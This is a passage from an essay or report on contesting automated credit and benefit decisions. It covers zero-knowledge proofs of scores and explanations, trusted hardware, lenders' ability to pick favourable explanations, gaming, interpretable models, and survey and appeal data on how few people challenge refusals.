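A real model can produce millions of equations. The lender's software combines them into a single claim that two long polynomials are identical, so the applicant's program doesn't have to check each equation. (A polynomial is a sum of powers of x, such as 3x² + 2x + 1.) The claim is true only if every equation holds. Two different polynomials whose highest power is one million can agree at no more than a million values of x. After the lender commits to its polynomials, a random process picks one value of x from more than 10⁷⁰ possibilities. If any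 equation is false, the polynomials will almost certainly differ at that value. The lender blends in random numbers so that the values it discloses there reveal nothing about the model.

In the original versions, the checker picked the random value during a live exchange. Today's software usually computes it from the lender's commitments with a hash function, the same kind of function used to make the commitments, so the lender can attach a finished proof to a letter.

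Lavin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, explain that many popular proof systems depend on public settings that someone generated from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number might be able to forge proofs. To reduce this risk, many people generate the settings together, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroyed their share. Other systems avoid the secret number, but their proofs are typically longer.

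The equations also use whole numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) warns that a dishonest company could deliberately cause a wrap-around to make a false result pass, and that some earlier systems had gaps that let companies cheat. Few applicants could judge whether the software guards against this, so most would depend on the specialists who wrote and tested it.

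The proof keeps the loan formula secret, but the scores may reveal it. Four applicants who pooled their inputs and scores could work out the formula's four numbers with school algebra. The lender could prevent this by proving only that an applicant's score was below 50. The problem hardly arises for a large model.

### Trusting a chip maker instead

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. A lender could score applicants inside such an area and send them the attestation, and an adviser could check the signature. The lender doesn't have to turn the model into equations, and the model runs at almost its normal speed. Uddin and colleagues describe this as the dominant approach in industry, with products from Intel, Amazon and Microsoft.

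The applicant then has to trust the chip maker and the service that vouches for its signatures. In 2018, however, researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that extracted the keys Intel's chips used to sign attestations, which would have let an attacker forge attestations. Another attack, Plundervolt, lowered a processor's voltage to cause errors in the sealed area. Intel responded to both, but a lender usually controls the machine that scores its applicants, so it has more opportunity than any outsider to try a new attack.

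*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates the extra computation as low for trusted hardware and moderate to high for proofs. For a scoring model with a few dozen inputs, a proof should take seconds, so the lender would save little time by using trusted hardware instead. The saving is much larger for language models, where proving a single pass can take more than 13 minutes, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

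### Proving an explanation

A proof that the score is 41 does not explain the score. The lender could attach a valid proof to a misleading explanation, and it has a motive to, because an honest explanation might help the applicant sue. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves the explanation as well.

The system uses LIME, a popular feature attribution method. To explain one decision, LIME generates several hundred fictional applicants who differ slightly from the real one and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs that approximates the model's outputs for these applicants, and gives the inputs with the largest weights as the explanation. A dishonest lender could use a less objectionable model for the fictional applicants, choose them to get the explanation it wanted, or adjust LIME's settings until an embarrassing input no longer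 appeared in the explanation.

With ExpProof, the lender first commits to its model and a random number, and either commits to the settings or publishes them. The applicant then sends another random number. The two numbers together determine the invented people, so neither side can choose them. The proof covers the model's answer for every invented person. Fitting the weighted sum inside a proof would be slow, so the lender fits it separately and proves only that no other sum would do noticeably better.

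The researchers tested this on three standard datasets, two of them about credit, with 14 to 23 inputs per person. They used neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests that combined five or six decision trees for each answer. Each explanation used 300 invented people and listed five inputs.

| Model | Method | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
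| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

BorderLIME handles applicants far below the pass mark. The model refuses all 300 people who resemble them, so LIME has no difference in decisions to explain. BorderLIME therefore moves away from the applicant in a few random directions until the decision changes, and explains the model at the nearest point where it does. That point is also a rough counterfactual explanation, which ExpProof does not disclose but a lender could.

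The proofs are smaller than a typical photo, and an applicant's adviser could check one on an ordinary computer. The lender does nearly all the computing. To prove a LIME explanation from the small neural network for each of its 765,000 monthly disputes, Equifax would need about 21 of the researchers' 64-processor servers running around the clock, which a large credit bureau could afford.

ExpProof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model. It does not show that the explanation is faithful, since LIME only approximates the model. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a lender could train a model to be biased but produce harmless-looking explanations. To rule that out, the lender would also have to prove how it trained the model.

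### Costs for the models that lenders use

Each ExpProof proof covers 300 answers from the model, so proving one score should take much less computation. Uddin and colleagues proved a result about 1,024 mortgage applicants in about four seconds, using a simple model with four inputs. They expect using 16 to 20 inputs to increase the time by a small factor, but they have not measured this.

Lenders also use boosted trees, which add up the answers of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. EZKL, the widely used software that ExpProof also runs on, rejected a boosted model of only ten trees when Uddin and colleagues tried to load it. This is mostly a limitation of the software. A tree with ten levels can contain 1,023 questions, but each applicant's prediction uses only ten of them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning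 in Communication Network* (2023) reports that, with one method, the work of proving a tree's prediction grows only with the depth of the tree and the number of inputs.

Melissaris and colleagues, some of them at the bank JPMorgan, developed a way for a company to prove that it trained a boosted-tree model correctly on data it had cryptographically committed to. They tested the method on three datasets, including one on credit defaults. The proof requires rounding, and the rounded model's accuracy stayed within 1% of the standard software's. A lender would have to use the rounded model for its real decisions, because the original might give a different answer to someone close to the pass mark. The lender and the checker run the proof together, so the method suits a regulator better than an applicant who receives a decision letter.

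Tying a proof to a published commitment can take longer than proving the calculation itself. *Artemis* (2024) reports that one common method made proofs 3.3 to 18.5 times slower, depending on the model. Newer methods add much less time, in some cases 14% to 30%. It therefore matters whether a reported speed includes the commitment, because a proof without it is faster but shows an applicant nothing useful.

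### Proving how a model treats groups

The lender can also prove facts about its model's results for many applicants without disclosing anyone's record. Uddin and colleagues tried this with real US mortgage applications from 2022. They measured the difference between their model's approval rates for white and nonwhite applicants.

A bank that chose its own test cases could pick ones that make it look good, so in this design a bank examiner issues a number that determines the sample. The researchers used 32,768 applicants in 32 batches. The proof for each batch was 774 KB and took about 0.04 seconds to check. The proofs gave a gap of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 in the full test data.

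An earlier run with one batch of 1,024 gave a gap of 14.6 points, while the full data at that stage showed 9.1. The proof was valid, but the sample was too small. One faulty record had also distorted the model. Its ratio of loan to property value was implausibly high, probably because someone had entered a placeholder for a missing figure. The researchers noticed only because the record stalled one of the proofs. After they capped extreme values, the gap in the full data fell from 9.1 points to 6.5.

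A bank could still remove awkward applications from the pool before the examiner draws the sample. The researchers propose that banks commit to the whole pool when they file their regular reports, but they have not built this. *FairZK* (2025) describes a faster approach. According to Uddin and colleagues, it uses the model's weights and summary statistics to calculate a limit on unfairness, without running the model on each person. It handles models with tens of millions of weights, but similar shortcuts don't exist for every property.

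A proof also cannot show that the limit is sensible. A gap of 6.2 points fails a limit of 5 but passes a limit of 10, and a regulator or court has to choose the limit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that cryptographic certificates can give false assurance when the assumptions behind them do not hold.

### A valid proof of a wrong refusal

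The lender in the loan example could send the borrower a valid proof that the score is 41, but the refusal would still be wrong because the missed payment belongs to someone else. The borrower could discover the error from the list of inputs sent with the proof. If the lender withheld that list, the proof would give the borrower strong but misleading evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

The proof becomes useful once the borrower gets the entry corrected, because the lender then reruns the application and has to prove the new score, 56, against the same published commitment. The lender cannot keep its refusal by quietly switching to the version with a weight of 60, which would reject even the corrected file.

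Some researchers want to extend the proof to the data. Each source, such as a bank, an employer or a phone company, would digitally sign its records, and the lender would have to prove that every input had a valid signature. This would stop a lender from inventing or altering an entry. It would not stop the error in the loan example, because the stranger's debt is a genuine record that the phone company would sign, but it was attached to the wrong person. To catch that, the signed record would have to include an identifier such as a national ID number, and the lender would have to prove that it matched the applicant's. A system that matches people by name and address, as Telangana's does, could not pass such a check.

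Applicants could also supply signed evidence themselves. The TLSNotary protocol lets people prove that a particular website sent them particular data, so a borrower could prove what their bank's website shows without handing over a password. *Artemis* reports that one way of tying such a proof to a whole web page took up to 71 seconds. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that researchers have focused on proving models' outputs and have done little work on data preparation, the stage where a wrong match happens.

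A proof can catch a bug only if the bug appeared after the lender committed to the model. Suppose the committed formula is correct but the live program divides debts by the wrong income, so that a clean file scores 48.5. The lender could not prove that score. If the mistake were already in the committed formula, every proof would be valid, and someone would have to compare the model with the written rule to find it. An auditor could do this confidentially, or an agency could publish its code.

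A proof of one score does not show that the rule is lawful, but the lender can also prove some facts about the rule. Kroll and colleagues mention proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were different, or that a policy uses certain data only for certain purposes. A proof that Uber's and Lyft's base prices depend only on the route, the time and local demand would answer the question that Consumer Reports' volunteers could not settle. These proofs would not rule out the use of stand-ins for ethnicity, such as postcodes, and they cannot help a borrower whose missed payment was the bank's own fault.

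The applicant also needs to know that everyone else faced the same model. A lender could commit to both a lenient model and a strict one, quote the strict commitment to applicants from certain districts, and still produce valid proofs for everyone. A public register would prevent this if the applicant's program took the commitment from the register rather than the lender's letter. Lenders have good reasons to run several models, such as one for mortgages and another for small loans, and some retrain them every month. The register would therefore have to specify which applicants each model covers, and the lender would have to prove that the applicant was one of them.

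### Who uses such proofs

No lender, ride-hailing platform or benefits agency seems to give people proofs of this kind. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offers them as a product, and concluded that the technique still needs research and development, mainly because proofs for the largest models take too much computation. That reason does not apply to ordinary scoring models.

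These proofs are already widely used in blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, as Lavin and colleagues describe. Lenders lack the institutions to support them, since the register that Uddin and colleagues propose for bank supervisors does not exist. They also have no reason to start using the proofs, because neither the GDPR nor the American notice rules require a lender to prove that its explanation is true.

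If lenders adopt the technique, regulators may benefit before applicants do. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through a case in which a financial institution proves to an auditing company that its credit scores came from the approved model. Banks have a motive to prefer this because they now often have to send examiners the model's weights and customers' records. Applicants would gain if the auditor then signed the commitment and the bank had to prove each disputed score against it. Luck and colleagues describe the same arrangement for an insurer's customers. A bank that had already built the system for its regulator could extend it to applicants at little extra cost, but would have no reason to unless a law required it.

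## Trade secrecy and trust in explanations

Zero-knowledge proofs appeal to lenders because they keep the model secret. Deployers also cite secrecy when they refuse to hand over code, weights or detailed reasons. Some supporters of a right to reasons accept this secrecy because they think a good explanation tells a person enough. Others doubt that anyone should trust an explanation written by the organisation they are challenging.

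### The deployers' case

A lender may spend years collecting repayment records and building a model from them. If it had to publish the model, rivals could use it for free, and lenders would have less reason to build good ones. This would also hurt applicants, since a better model refuses fewer people who would have repaid. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that even counterfactual explanations can leak information that lets people steal or game a proprietary model.

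Fraud checks can stop working once people know how they work. If a welfare office inspects every expense claim above 1,000 euros and publishes that limit, dishonest claimants will claim 990, and the office will spend its time on honest people with large bills.

Disclosure can also reveal other people's private information. Some programs produce a counterfactual by finding a real person in the lender's data whom the model accepted. An applicant in a small town who reads that the lender would have accepted a 41-year-old vet with three children may know who that is. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) cites research on linking explanations to real people, and on using explanations to find out whether someone's record was in the training data.

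These are good reasons to withhold some things but not others. A lender can protect its customers by comparing an applicant with an invented person. The welfare office can keep its limit secret and still show a claimant the two receipts that it thinks are for the same boiler. A lender worried about copying can withhold its model's weights and still list the applicant's own data. None of these reasons justifies hiding the stranger's missed payment from the borrower in the loan example.

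### Gaming and improvement

The fear that people will game a known rule is harder to assess, because lenders want applicants to change some of their behaviour. In the loan example, an applicant who pays off debts until the monthly payments fall from 700 to 250 euros raises their score from 41 to 50 and becomes more likely to repay the loan. Another applicant could gain the same 9 points by moving the debts into a cousin's name and continuing to pay them. This is gaming, because it raises the score without raising the chance of repayment, but the lender's file would look the same in both cases.

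Some inputs are much easier to manipulate than others. Few people can fake ten years of paid bills, but anyone can change how they use their phone, which some lenders in poorer countries use to score people. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment in Kenya with an app that imitated such lenders. The researchers paid participants according to rules about their phone use and told some of them the rules. Participants changed their habits to fit, which made ordinary models less accurate. Models that accounted for how hard each habit was to change did better, even when participants knew the rules.

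Colombia's government scored households for poverty, and those below a cutoff qualified for social programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a cluster of households suddenly appeared just below the cutoff around the time the government gave local officials the scoring formula. They blame corrupt officials, so part of the lesson is that someone should have checked the records.

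The company behind FICO, the best-known American credit score, publishes the approximate weights of the score's five categories, with payment history at 35%. In the 2000s, brokers charged people with poor credit records to be added as authorised users on strangers' well-kept credit cards, so that the cards' history appeared in the buyers' files. The company responded by changing the formula, and it still publishes the weights.

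These cases suggest that gaming is a problem when an input is easy to change or nobody verifies it. Lenders that rely on such inputs have the strongest case for secrecy, but their applicants also have the best reason to dispute a refusal, because an input that is easy to fake may reveal little about whether an honest person will repay. The cases don't show how much money a lender would lose by disclosing its formula, and good evidence on that is scarce.

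### Different methods, different reasons

If a lender keeps its model secret, it also decides how to explain it. This would matter less if all reasonable methods gave the same reasons, but even the loan formula is enough to show that they don't. Here are the results of three standard ways of dividing the refused applicant's score among the inputs:

| Method | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payment | Largest |
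|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score per unit of the input | +10 | −40 | −15 | Debt ratio |
| That change times the applicant's own value | +20 | −14 | −15 | Income |
| Difference from an average applicant who scores 70 | −8 | −6 | −15 | Missed payment |

All the sums are correct. The first method measures how sensitive the score is to each input, the second how many points each input contributed, and the third how the applicant compares with others. Income counts in the applicant's favour in the second row and against them in the third. The first row also depends on the units. If the lender recorded the debt ratio as 35 instead of 0.35, the figure for the debt ratio would be −0.4, and it would rank last instead of first.

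For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against the refusal.

The researchers then applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs each. They compared each pair of methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs had a negative correlation for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger in a set of German credit records with 20 inputs. It was also at least as strong for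 neural networks as for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had encountered conflicting explanations at work how they resolved the conflicts. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as relying on a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. The other two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful, meaning closer to what drove the model's output.

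Four of the six methods work from a model's slopes, and lenders may never use them. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), research on credit scoring mostly covers the other two, LIME and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values). These two also have problems. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's in repeated runs. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rated both methods highly unstable for a neural network on two financial datasets.

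Tests of how faithfully an explanation reflects the model can also conflict, so they don't settle which explanation to trust. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as the choice of reference applicant, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

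### When the lender chooses the explanation

Model owners can deliberately produce misleading explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that owners rarely need to, because they can choose from many defensible explanations.

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations computed after a decision can't give an applicant grounds for trust or a sound basis for a challenge. Engineers debugging their own model want an accurate explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan would prefer one that the applicant can't use against it. Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complex model has no single true reason for its output that an expert could find, only different summaries of how it behaves. The bank can therefore pick a summary that suits it, and a judge has no standard for calling another one more correct.

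Their experiments support the claim that there are many explanations to choose from. For a model trained on the German credit records, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. SHAP attributed a large share of one income prediction to the person's age, while another method attributed the largest share to capital gains. They note that the bank controls the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself.

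A regulator could prescribe the first three instead of leaving them to the bank. It would then matter much less that no method is the only correct one. For example, nobody can say exactly how much value a delivery van loses in a year, but once tax law sets a rate, an inspector can use it to prove that a company's figure is wrong.

The bank would still choose the model, and that choice can change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest on medical records to predict the progression of patients' diabetes. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ a lot even when their predictions matched. In the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that equally good models often give conflicting attributions.

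This objection is weaker than it looks, because two models that use the evidence differently ought to have different explanations. If the bank has to commit to its model before it sees an application, it can't choose a model to get a convenient explanation for that applicant. It could still prefer a model whose explanations generally look harmless, but that is a choice about how to treat everyone, and a regulator can test the model for it.

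The argument therefore works well against current American law, which lets lenders choose among methods, and against the GDPR, which doesn't specify one. It is much less convincing against a system with a prescribed method and a committed model. One experiment is troubling under any system, though. Bordt and colleagues trained a model to recognise breast cancer, then trained the same kind of model on random labels, so that it learned nothing useful. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart, so an applicant can't judge from an explanation whether the model behind it is any good.

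### A method fixed in advance

If lenders could freely choose which explanations to give, regulators would find it difficult to catch the dishonest lenders later. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, compared ordinary explanations with selectively chosen ones. Random variation between runs often had a larger effect than the selection, and in 25 of 100 comparisons the selected explanations scored better on a standard measure of quality. Auditors could struggle to detect the selection even with the company's code. Hinns and colleagues recommend standardised, reproducible procedures rather than reliance on detection.

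The regulator would also have to pick a good method, and which method is good depends on what the explanation is for. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons in a refusal notice, and the bank applied for a patent. Shanklin and colleagues show how this can fail someone with a wrong entry on file. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons would include only the late payments and the applications. If the figure for credit use is wrong, correcting it would remove the whole 4, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

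Ranking each input by the effect of correcting it alone would solve this case, but it could leave out entries that caused a penalty. If a penalty applies when either of two entries is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

The regulator can avoid much of this problem by requiring lenders to send a list of every recorded input and the ranked reasons. A list of 30 inputs would fit on a page and wouldn't reveal the weights. A lender could also prove that it ran the prescribed method on its committed model, as Yadav and colleagues did for LIME.

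The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national authorities, might be able to prescribe a method. Truth on the Market reported that the Council's compromise text of May 2026 would have the board set out the criteria for decisions under Article 22 in guidelines. Truth on the Market objected that courts generally won't review such guidelines, which is a fair concern if the board chooses badly.

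### Testing the model from outside

Bordt and colleagues think an examiner who can run cases through the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions. In the loan example, the examiner would rerun the application without the missed payment and get 56 instead of 41. To look for discrimination, the examiner would run thousands of applications and compare groups.

Applicants can't do the same by pooling their letters. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an auditor who sees only a sample of people, with the decision and explanation for each. An explanation such as LIME's describes how the model treats people similar to the applicant, so the auditor needs several such people to check it. If "similar" means being in the same fifth of applicants on every input, and the inputs are unrelated, one applicant in 125 is similar to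 a given person when there are three inputs, and one in 95 trillion when there are 20. Real inputs are related, so the true figure is less extreme, but they prove that the number of cases needed can become impractically large. They conclude that groups of users can't check such explanations and that an auditor needs deeper access to the model, though their proof doesn't cover Shapley values. A regulator that can run invented applicants through the model avoids much of the difficulty, because it can create as many similar people as it needs.

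Explanations may still help such a regulator. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed. But the paper leaves audits with incorrect explanations to later research, so a regulator could rely on this reduction only if it already trusted the explanations.

An outsider could reconstruct the model with enough queries. Deployers can therefore reasonably insist that only regulators or auditors with a duty of confidentiality be allowed unlimited testing. Applicants must then depend on an institution to test the model or on the small number of queries they are allowed.

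### Showing the model only to an expert

Confidential disclosure to a court's expert meets most of the deployers' objections, because the expert has no reason to compete with them, manipulate a score or publish customers' records. The Court of Justice has taken this approach to trade secrets, letting the authority or court see the material and decide what the person may know.

An expert with the code and training data can check that the lender computed its explanations properly, and can retrain the model to see how much they depended on arbitrary choices. Bordt and colleagues point out that this could take a lot of staff, and that the expert still couldn't say which explanation is correct. It would be more useful for the expert to check whether the lender applied its stated rule to the recorded inputs. But the applicant has to see those inputs to catch errors such as the stranger's missed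 payment.

Few people will get an expert to examine a decision about a small loan. Disclosure to experts works better for a system that affects thousands of people, because one examination can serve them all.

### Models that people can read

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects explaining complex models after the fact. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of people, it is wrong for the other 10%, and people don't know which group they are in. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants organisations to use models that people can follow directly, such as a short list of factors that each add points to a score.

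Rudin argues that simple models are often only negligibly less accurate than complex ones when the data consist of meaningful entries such as income and missed payments, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. Two of the studies above trained several models on the same German credit records, which provides a small test of her claim. The table shows the share of people each model classified correctly.

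| Model | Krishna and colleagues | Bordt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74% | 74% |
| Random forest | 75% | not tested |
| Boosted trees | 69% | 76% |
| Neural network | 70% | not tested |

Logistic regression, the only simple model here, does about as well as the best of the others. But this is weak evidence, because about 70% of the people in these records were good risks, so a lender that approved everyone would also be right about 70% of the time. Krishna and colleagues also tested their models on only 200 people, so a difference of one percentage point amounts to two applicants.

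Complex models do somewhat better in larger comparisons. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) summarises a decade of credit-scoring studies, in which combinations of many decision trees beat logistic regression by a margin that was "material but not overwhelming". A lender that decides a million applications makes 10,000 more mistakes for each percentage point of accuracy it gives up. Applicants have an interest in accuracy too, because some of those mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid.

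Logistic regression, however, may not be the best simple model. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) lists others, including scoring systems with a few whole-number points and additive models, which give each input its own curve. A fair test would compare the complex model with the best of these.

A simple model also gives a lender less room to choose its explanation, because the lender can show applicants the whole calculation. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that tested this where the parties' interests conflict. A lender could still keep a simple model secret, but if it tells applicants their points, a few of them could soon work out the formula together. Lenders therefore have a commercial reason to prefer complex models even when those models are no more accurate.

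Rudin also proposes, more modestly, that organisations using an opaque model should report how accurate the best readable alternative would be. A regulator could then weigh the difference in accuracy against applicants' ability to check their own refusals. At present, a lender doesn't have to tell applicants this difference, and may never have measured it.

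## Whether individuals can carry the burden

Even if a lender uses a readable formula, sends applicants every input it recorded and proves that it did the arithmetic correctly, a refused applicant still has to read its letter, notice any mistake, find evidence and argue with the lender. Scholars disagree about whether the law should rely on people to do this.

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, think the burden should not fall on individuals. They compare the right to an explanation with consent to online privacy policies. Consent is supposed to give people control of their data, but in practice they tick a box under terms they haven't read and can't negotiate, which gives the company permission. Edwards and Veale fear a similar "transparency fallacy" with explanations, because most people have too little time, money and expertise to use them. Those who make the effort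 may also find that nothing changes, as when Bismillah Bee proved that Telangana's system had matched her husband to the wrong car and officials then refused her for a different reason.

Some harms are also invisible to any one person. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names associated with different racial groups. On one of the two websites she used, a name associated with black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. Each person saw only an advert they could ignore, so it is hard to say that anyone made a significant decision about them. The law's extra protection against decisions based on race would have been hard to invoke too. *Slave to the Algorithm* points out that Sweeney would have needed to know which inputs the system used, which is what an explanation was supposed to tell her.

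*Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on online marketplaces whose invitations from clients gradually stop. The platform may have ranked them lower, demand may have fallen, or clients may have preferred someone else. Freelancers have little to contest because they can't point to a single refusal.

Regulators, unions and legislators can act without waiting for a complaint. Edwards and Veale see more promise in making organisations assess the risks of a system before they use it, and in certification by outsiders. A union's expert can test a system once on behalf of thousands of workers. A ban requires even less effort from individuals. If a platform may not close accounts without a human decision, drivers benefit even if they have never heard of the rule. When the Dutch regulator fined Uber, it also penalised the company for its treatment of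 drivers who had never complained.

Defenders of the individual right point to what the affected person knows. The Dutch regulator documented the case of Jason, whom a housing allocation system never invited to viewings. He made an access request and found that the software had miscalculated his income. He was probably the only person who had both a reason to check that calculation and the knowledge to see that it was wrong.

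There is also a moral argument for letting individuals contest decisions. Suppose a loan model wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, and inspectors approve it because every alternative is worse. That may be the right choice for applicants as a whole, but the people wrongly refused can only get a loan by contesting the refusal. Without the right to do that, they have to accept the mistake because the institution finds its overall error rate tolerable.

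Regulators may also do too little. In their July 2026 letter *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom told the Dutch regulator's new chair that compliance with data protection law was poor and asked for more enforcement.

### Knowing and complaining

The Dutch regulator commissioned a survey of what people know about these rights and published it in April 2026. According to PPC Land, the research firm Invior invited 10,000 members of its citizens' panel in April 2025, and 1,480 completed the questionnaire. Of these, 89% knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data, but 37% did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

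The share of people who don't know about the real right is probably higher than the survey found. The researchers also listed a made-up right, "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% of respondents believed they had it. People evidently tick rights that sound plausible, so some of the 63% who seemed to know the real one were probably guessing. People who join a citizens' panel and answer its surveys may also be better informed than average.

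Nineteen percent of respondents had experienced an adverse decision that the organisation responsible could not explain. The question was not limited to automated decisions. Of this group, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the regulator and 39% did not complain at all. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know they could, 27% did not know where or how, and only 20% thought the matter was not serious enough. The groups are small (the 5% who contacted the regulator are about 14 people), but better information could address the main reasons for not complaining.

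People also have to suspect that software was involved. When the researchers described someone who browses for party supplies and then sees adverts for them, 87% thought an algorithm was probably responsible, but only 36% thought so in a case like Jason's. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch regulator, has similarly pointed out that people cannot respond to an algorithm profiling them as possible fraudsters if they do not know about it.

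Access requests are better known, but Uber's drivers needed years of litigation to get the important parts of their files.

### Spotting a mistake

A person who gets an explanation still has to notice that the decision is wrong. Experiments suggest that explanations can make this harder.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants could see how the model calculated them. When the model had few inputs, seeing the calculation helped people anticipate its predictions. But participants who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

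In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI system as they judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test. Participants who also saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right, and did no better than those who got only the advice.

These results suggest that laypeople are poor judges of a model's reasoning. They are weaker evidence about people like the borrower with the stranger's debt, because the participants, like those who rated counterfactual explanations, had no records of their own to check. A better test would give people decisions based on their own records, plant errors in some of those records, and count how many errors people found with each kind of letter. No such experiment seems to exist.

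For now, lenders would do well to put the recorded facts at the top of the letter and the weights further down, because an experiment with apartment prices suggests that extra detail about the model can distract people.

### What appeals reveal

The best figures on who appeals come from American health insurance. They cover all refusals, including those employees made without software, so they measure how people use a right to appeal, not how well models decide.

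Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance for people on Medicare, the federal programme mainly for those over 65. The insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers refusals to pay for treatment that patients have already had, under plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov.

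| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to a skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, after treatment, 2024 | under 1% | about a third |

The middle row comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

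The right to appeal clearly helps those who use it. The first row implies that insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals in one year. But few people appeal, even though doctors can often help with the paperwork, help that refused borrowers don't get. Many don't know they can appeal beyond their insurer. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a right to take a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. On HealthCare.gov, people took just 4% of their failed appeals to outside review.

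The 80.7% is the share of appeals that succeeded, and most refusals are never appealed. At the 2024 rates, patients appeal 115 of every 1,000 refusals and win 93. Nobody has re-examined the other 885. From the appeals alone, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if all 885 were correct, to about 98%, if none were.

The people who appeal are not a random sample. Doctors are more likely to appeal the refusal of a scan when they are sure the patient needs it, so appealed cases tend to be stronger than the rest. But some of the people with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal, which has the opposite effect. A successful appeal also does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that the patient supplied later.

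A random sample avoids the problem. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the HHS inspector general, sampled 250 requests that 15 of the largest insurers had refused in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined some of the medical records. The report estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

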